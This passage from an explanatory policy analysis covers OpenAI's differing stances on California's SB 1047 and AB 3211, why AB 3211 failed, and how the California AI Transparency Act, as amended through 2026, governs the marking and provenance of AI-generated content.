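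Saunders and Kokotajlo were not neutral, since they had resigned because they no longer trusted OpenAI to develop AI safely, but two of their arguments were strong. They wrote that Congress showed no sign of acting and that if it ever did, it could override California's law. Passing SB 1047 would not have prevented the federal rules OpenAI said it wanted. They also pointed out that the bill covered anyone doing business in California, so a company could not escape it by moving its offices. A company could still have withheld its models from Californians, a risk Kwon's letter also raised.

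An OpenAI spokesperson rejected the former employees' "mischaracterization of our position," Digital Trends reported, and the company stood by its case for federal policy. Kwon's August 21 letter had left room for state laws, saying that states could make "targeted AI policies" on issues such as bias in hiring and deepfakes. He wrote it five days before Reuters reported OpenAI's support for AB 3211, so OpenAI did not invent the exception afterward to answer its critics.

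The line Kwon drew is defensible. States run elections and prosecute fraud, and deepfakes are a problem for both. State officials have no special knowledge of biological weapons and little access to classified information about them. Someone could sincerely want California to regulate fake videos and the federal government to regulate models that might help terrorists.

This case does not justify applying the argument about a patchwork of state laws only to SB 1047. An image generator has users in every state, and 50 different rules on marking its output would be at least as troublesome as 50 rules on safety testing. TechNet made the patchwork argument against AB 3211 and cited Biden's executive order in support, as Kwon had done against SB 1047. The order was as much a reason for California to wait on labeling rules as on safety rules.

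The August text of AB 3211 reduced the danger of conflicting rules by relying on industry standards and federal testing guidelines. But SB 1047 also required developers to consider federal guidance, so the two bills hardly differed on this point. OpenAI's positions did not contradict each other outright, but its preference for federal rules can't have been its only reason for opposing SB 1047. A year later, OpenAI (2025) again warned Newsom about a "patchwork of state rules."

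### Possible motives

Mowshowitz suggested that OpenAI might have supported AB 3211 to head off other bills, to gain an advantage over its competitors, or because it believed the bill was good policy.

The theory about other bills is that Newsom might have felt pressure to sign some AI law, and AB 3211 could have given him an alternative to SB 1047. Supporting AB 3211 would also have helped OpenAI answer the charge that it opposed all regulation. OpenAI's positions on the two bills did become public within a week of each other. However, a labeling law would have done nothing about catastrophic risks, so signing AB 3211 would have given Newsom no obvious reason to reject SB 1047. No public evidence shows that OpenAI proposed such a trade.

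Mowshowitz's theory about competitors relied partly on a tool OpenAI had never released. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in August 2024 that OpenAI had a watermark for ChatGPT's text that was 99.9% effective by the company's own measure, given enough text. OpenAI had held it back for about a year, partly because it feared losing users. In an OpenAI survey, nearly 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use it less if it added watermarks and a rival did not. A law that forced every company to watermark text would have removed that worry, and Mowshowitz believed no rival had comparable technology.

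This theory is a poor explanation for OpenAI's support of the August bill, which did not cover text. Google also already had a text watermark. Mowshowitz thought OpenAI's tool might have satisfied the old exemption for existing systems, but the tool could recognize only text that already carried its watermark, and the exemption was gone by June. OpenAI was also not on the official list of supporters in June or mid-August, while the bill still covered text. The theory would be more plausible if OpenAI wrote its undated letter in the days just before August 22.

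A more plausible advantage was that OpenAI would have escaped some of the bill's duties. Meta and Google, two of its main competitors, would have had to label uploads on their platforms. Developers of open-weight image models would have struggled to keep users from switching off the marking, while OpenAI kept its image models on its own servers. These effects show only that OpenAI could have benefited. Microsoft, its largest backer, would also have faced some of the same platform costs as Meta and Google.

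Mowshowitz doubted that sincere belief was the main reason. The best evidence of sincere belief is that OpenAI had promised to mark AI-made images and audio in 2023, before AB 3211 existed, and had begun adopting C2PA's standard without any law requiring it. But its conduct on text suggests that this belief had limits. OpenAI was willing to mark images, where it had little to lose, but held back on text when it thought that marking would drive customers away.

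Prior promises can't explain why OpenAI treated the two bills differently. Saunders and Kokotajlo noted that it had also volunteered for most of what SB 1047 required, in commitments to the White House and at a 2024 AI summit in Seoul. SB 1047 would have added outside enforcement of those promises, and breaking them would have cost much more than violating AB 3211. The simplest explanation is that OpenAI accepted a cheap, predictable obligation and resisted one with large and uncertain liability. Its full letter to Wicks, and any amendments it requested before August 22, would show whether it had first bargained to make AB 3211 cheap to comply with.

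## Why was there no Senate vote, and what became law instead?

Neither Wicks nor any senator appears to have explained publicly why the Senate never voted on AB 3211. The most likely reason is that the Legislature had just passed SB 942, a narrower bill on the same subject, while trade groups were still fighting the rest of AB 3211. SB 942 created the California AI Transparency Act. In 2025 Wicks added rules for platforms, download sites and cameras to that law, and the Legislature revised it again in 2026.

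### August 31, 2024

On August 31, the last day the Legislature could pass most bills in its two-year session, the Senate moved AB 3211 to the inactive file "at the request of Senator Gonzalez," according to CalMatters. The inactive file is a list of bills that a chamber has set aside. A bill can return from it only during the same session, so AB 3211 expired. The Assembly had passed the bill in May, although Digital Policy Alert's *Rejected California Provenance, Authenticity and Watermarking Standards Act* attributes the bill's failure to that chamber.

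The request is probably weak evidence of Lena Gonzalez's opinion of the bill. Wicks sits in the Assembly, so a senator had to make the request. Gonzalez was the Senate majority leader and belonged to none of the three Senate committees that had considered AB 3211. Majority leaders often handle floor procedure. For example, in a September 2025 session that CalMatters transcribed, Gonzalez moved to let the Senate adopt late amendments that its leaders had approved. The official record does not show who wanted AB 3211 set aside.

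Wicks afterward called it unfortunate that the Senate had not taken up a bill that "was model policy for the rest of the nation," according to KQED's *How California Lawmakers' AI Bills Could Set a New Code of Conduct*. She planned to reintroduce it but gave no reason for its failure. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025) says only that the bill "died on the Senate Floor."

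The Office of Senate Floor Analyses listed 50 Assembly bills awaiting a Senate vote that Saturday, six of them by Wicks. If the Senate had passed AB 3211, the Assembly would still have had to approve the Senate's changes before midnight. But the bill had been ready for a vote since August 26, so the crowded schedule explains why some bills failed but not why this one did.

The late rewrite of AB 3211 is a weaker explanation for the lack of a vote. SB 942 was also amended on August 23, and it passed the Assembly on August 28 and the Senate a day later, according to the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 942* (2024). Amendments that late therefore did not rule out a vote, although some senators may have wanted more time to study the extensive changes to AB 3211.

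Industry opposition may have mattered more. On August 26, TechNet and its allies proposed continuing the discussion the following year, which is what happened, though that doesn't prove they caused the delay. The bill needed 21 votes on the Senate floor. In committee, 17 different senators had voted for stricter versions and only Republicans had voted against them, so a majority was probably within reach. Opponents could still have persuaded Senate leaders not to call the vote.

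The passage of SB 942 is the explanation that best fits the timing. Signing both bills would have given the largest AI companies two sets of marking rules, with different definitions, penalties and enforcers. It was too late to remove the overlap once SB 942 passed, because California's constitution requires a bill's final text to be public for 72 hours before the vote. Wicks's next bill also fits this explanation, since it left the marking of AI content to SB 942 and covered what that law had left out. But the evidence is circumstantial. Josh Becker, the Democratic senator who wrote SB 942, had voted for AB 3211 in committee on August 15, so he evidently did not think then that one bill made the other unnecessary.

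### What SB 942 required

Governor Newsom signed SB 942 in September 2024, the same month he vetoed SB 1047. The law applied only to providers of generative AI systems that were publicly accessible in California and had more than 1 million monthly visitors or users, so it excluded the hobbyists and small developers that AB 3211 would have covered.

These providers had to put a latent disclosure, a machine-readable mark that people don't notice, in the images, video and audio their systems made. The mark had to identify the provider, the system and its version, and the time of creation, and include a unique identifier. It also had to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove," as far as technically feasible. This wording is stronger than AB 3211's final "difficult to remove or disassociate," but the feasibility exception may cancel much of the difference.

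Providers also had to give users the option of adding a manifest disclosure, meaning a label that people can see or hear. This was useful to honest people, but someone trying to deceive others would have declined it.

Finally, each provider had to offer a free tool that could check an uploaded file or a web link. The tool only had to recognize content from that provider's own systems, so someone who saw a suspicious video would have had to guess which company's AI had made it or try one tool after another. The California Legislature noted in its 2025 analysis of AB 853 that SB 942 alone put the burden of checking on the viewer.

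### What AB 853 added

Wicks's AB 853 moved much of that burden to platforms. Starting January 1, 2027, large online platforms must detect provenance data that follows widely adopted standards, show users what it indicates about whether content came from AI or a camera, and let them inspect it. To the extent technically feasible, they must also avoid knowingly stripping this data from content.

From the same date, sites that offer AI systems for download may not knowingly host any that do not place the disclosures the act requires. Cameras, phones and voice recorders first produced for sale in California on or after January 1, 2028, must offer a latent disclosure of the manufacturer, device and time of recording, and must add it by default. Manufacturers have to comply only as far as the technology and accepted standards allow.

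An earlier version of AB 853 was closer to AB 3211. The marked-up texts in CalMatters' *AB 853* (2025) show that it required conspicuous labels on platforms, banned tools designed mainly to remove latent disclosures, and required devices to tell users about the provenance settings and show when they were active. The Senate removed these provisions on September 5, 2025, and passed the bill six days later, which is further evidence that a bill can still pass after a late rewrite.

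AB 853 had passed the Assembly 58–2 in June, with 19 members not voting. In the Senate, the Judiciary Committee approved it 11–0 and the Appropriations Committee 5–2. It became law on October 13. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *California AI Transparency Act* (2025) lists CITED as the sponsor and, among the supporters, Consumer Reports, TechEquity Action and Truepic, which sells tools for authenticating photographs. The opponents were TechNet, the Computer and Communications Industry Association, the Consumer Technology Association, the Recording Industry Association of America and California Civil Liberties Advocacy.

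OpenAI, Microsoft and Adobe, which had supported AB 3211 a year earlier, appear on neither list, though they may have lobbied privately. NetChoice, the California Chamber of Commerce and Oakland Privacy, which had opposed AB 3211, are not on the lists either.

The Consumer Technology Association argued that AB 853 "attempts to legislate before the tools for compliance are widely available." TechNet added that it was too early to build on SB 942, which had not yet taken effect. They had a good case on recording devices. The Senate Judiciary Committee acknowledged that the technology for marking some kinds of recordings was still developing, which is why Wicks agreed to the delay. The objection was weaker for platforms, which only have to read data in formats already widely adopted.

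AB 853 was also cheaper for the state. The Department of Justice expected to spend about $1 million or less on it, below even the Department of Technology's itemized estimate for AB 3211. AB 853 relied on lawsuits and did not require the state to build a team of AI specialists. The AB 3211 estimate predated that bill's August rewrite, so the real difference was probably smaller.

AB 853 also postponed the start of the whole act from January 1 to August 2, 2026, to match the date in the EU AI Act. European regulators had helped shape AB 3211, and the chairs of a European working group later said that the law California did enact had been "instrumental" in drafting Europe's code of practice on marking AI content (Office of Senator Josh Becker, *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1*, 2026). Becker's press release gives the starting date as August 1, but the date in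 the statute is August 2.

### The 2026 revisions

Newsom signed Becker's SB 1000 on September 30, 2026, less than two months after the act came into force, and the bill took effect immediately. Its biggest change was removing the 1-million-user threshold, so the marking rules now cover anyone who produces a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in California. In August the law firm Morgan Lewis had warned in *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) that the bill could "vastly expand" the law.

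In this respect the act now goes further than AB 3211's August text, which covered only systems that could make realistic fakes. A generator that produces only cartoons, for example, now has to mark its images. The two main exceptions are systems designed mainly as assistive technology for people with disabilities, which are exempt until 2029, and video games without user-generated content.

SB 1000 also dropped the manifest disclosure. The Legislature said it was concerned that visible and hidden information might conflict and so damage trust. The bill renamed the detection tool a "disclosure verification tool," which is more accurate because the tool looks for marks and cannot recognize unmarked AI content. Providers may now send users to another company's tool and place reasonable limits on access to prevent misuse, as AB 3211's August text would also have allowed.

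The loss of the threshold could greatly affect open-weight models. Under AB 853 as passed, the rule for download sites probably covered only systems from providers with more than 1 million users. From January 2027 it will probably cover almost every downloadable image, video and audio model, however small its developer. Text-only models should be exempt because the disclosures do not apply to text. A site violates the rule only if it knows that a system lacks the required disclosures, and developers can still argue that marking was not technically feasible.

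SB 1000 partly resolves Mowshowitz's question about who is responsible when someone modifies a model so that it stops marking its output. According to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), a provider that knows an identifiable licensee has made such a change has 72 hours to end the license or notify the licensee. A notified licensee then has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it. If the licensee does neither, the provider must report it to the attorney general. Providers do not have to monitor their licensees, so the rule is workable for open-weight developers but also easy to evade.

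Newsom signed Wicks's AB 2713 on the same day. The Assembly had given it final approval 78–0 on August 28, according to GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026). The bill clarifies that platforms can let people inspect provenance data on the platform itself, through a link, or as a separate download. The downloaded data must be in a format that people can't easily attach to unrelated content, which should make it harder to pass off a fake using a genuine photograph's record. AB 2713 also extends the ban on stripping provenance data to files that users download from a platform. An early version would have raised the act's penalty from $5,000 to $5,500, but Wicks dropped the increase.

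Neither bill changed the later starting dates. The rules for platforms and hosting sites begin on January 1, 2027, and those for recording devices begin on January 1, 2028.

There is little evidence yet of how well the act works. No lawsuit under it appears to have become public by early December 2026. SB 1000 blocks any suit filed before it took effect if the revised act permits the conduct. *The Washington Post* tested eight platforms in 2025, before any of these rules applied, so its results are useful only as a baseline.

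### AB 3211 and current law compared

| Subject | AB 3211, August 23 text | Law as of December 2026 | Start of current rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Providers covered | Those whose systems can make realistic fakes | Nearly all whose systems are publicly accessible in California | In force |
| Marking AI content | Provenance data "difficult to remove or disassociate" | Latent disclosure "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove or tamper with," if technically feasible | In force |
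| Checking tool | The provider's own or a third party's | The same, and free | In force |
| Testing of marks | Under federal guidelines, with reports to the state | No rule | None |
| Removal tools | Ban on tools made mainly for deceptive removal | No general ban | None |
| Hosting sites | Only systems that let providers apply provenance data, as far as possible | Download sites may not knowingly offer systems that lack the required disclosures | January 2027 |
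| Platforms covered | At least 2 million unique monthly users in California | More than 2 million unique monthly users, with no mention of California | January 2027 |
| Marked content on platforms | Label provenance data found in synthetic content | Show standard provenance data for AI-made and camera-made content, and do not knowingly strip it | January 2027 |
| Unmarked content on platforms | "Unknown provenance" label | No prescribed label | None |
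| Platform reports | Annual report on deceptive synthetic content | No rule | None |
| New recording devices | Option to mark recordings | Option to mark recordings, on by default, if feasible | January 2028 |
| Older recording devices | Software update, if feasible and secure | No rule | None |
| Usual penalty | Up to $100,000 if deliberate or grossly negligent, otherwise up to $25,000 | $5,000 per violation, with each day a separate violation | In force |
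| Enforcer | Department of Technology | Attorney general, city attorneys and county counsels, through the courts | In force |

The current penalty starts small but accumulates daily, so a single continuing violation would cost $100,000 after 20 days, equal to AB 3211's maximum for one deliberate violation. The daily penalty provision covers providers, platforms and device makers but does not mention hosting sites. The law also does not specify whether a platform that mishandles 1,000 images in one day has committed one violation or 1,000.

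### One image under both sets of rules

Suppose someone uses a commercial image generator to make a realistic picture of a collapsed bridge and posts it on a large social network. AB 3211's August text would have required the company behind the generator to attach provenance data identifying the picture as synthetic and naming the company. The network would have had to label the picture, let viewers tap the label for details, and add its own name and the time of posting to the provenance data.

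From January 2027, the law requires the company to embed a fuller record, including its system's version and whether the system created the picture or altered an existing one. If the record follows a widely adopted standard, the network has to tell viewers that the picture is AI-generated and name the system that made it. It must also leave the record in place when somebody downloads the picture. For a marked picture, the current law is stronger than AB 3211, which did not expressly forbid platforms from stripping provenance data.

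If the person posts a screenshot instead, the attached metadata is lost. AB 3211 would have required the network to label the screenshot "unknown provenance." Current law doesn't require that label, but it does require the network's interface to tell users whether provenance data is present. It is unclear from the text whether showing nothing is enough when there is none.

A watermark in the pixels might survive the screenshot, but the network has to act on it only if it meets a widely adopted standard. Otherwise, the viewer would have to suspect the picture, guess which company's AI made it, and find a tool that can read that company's watermark.
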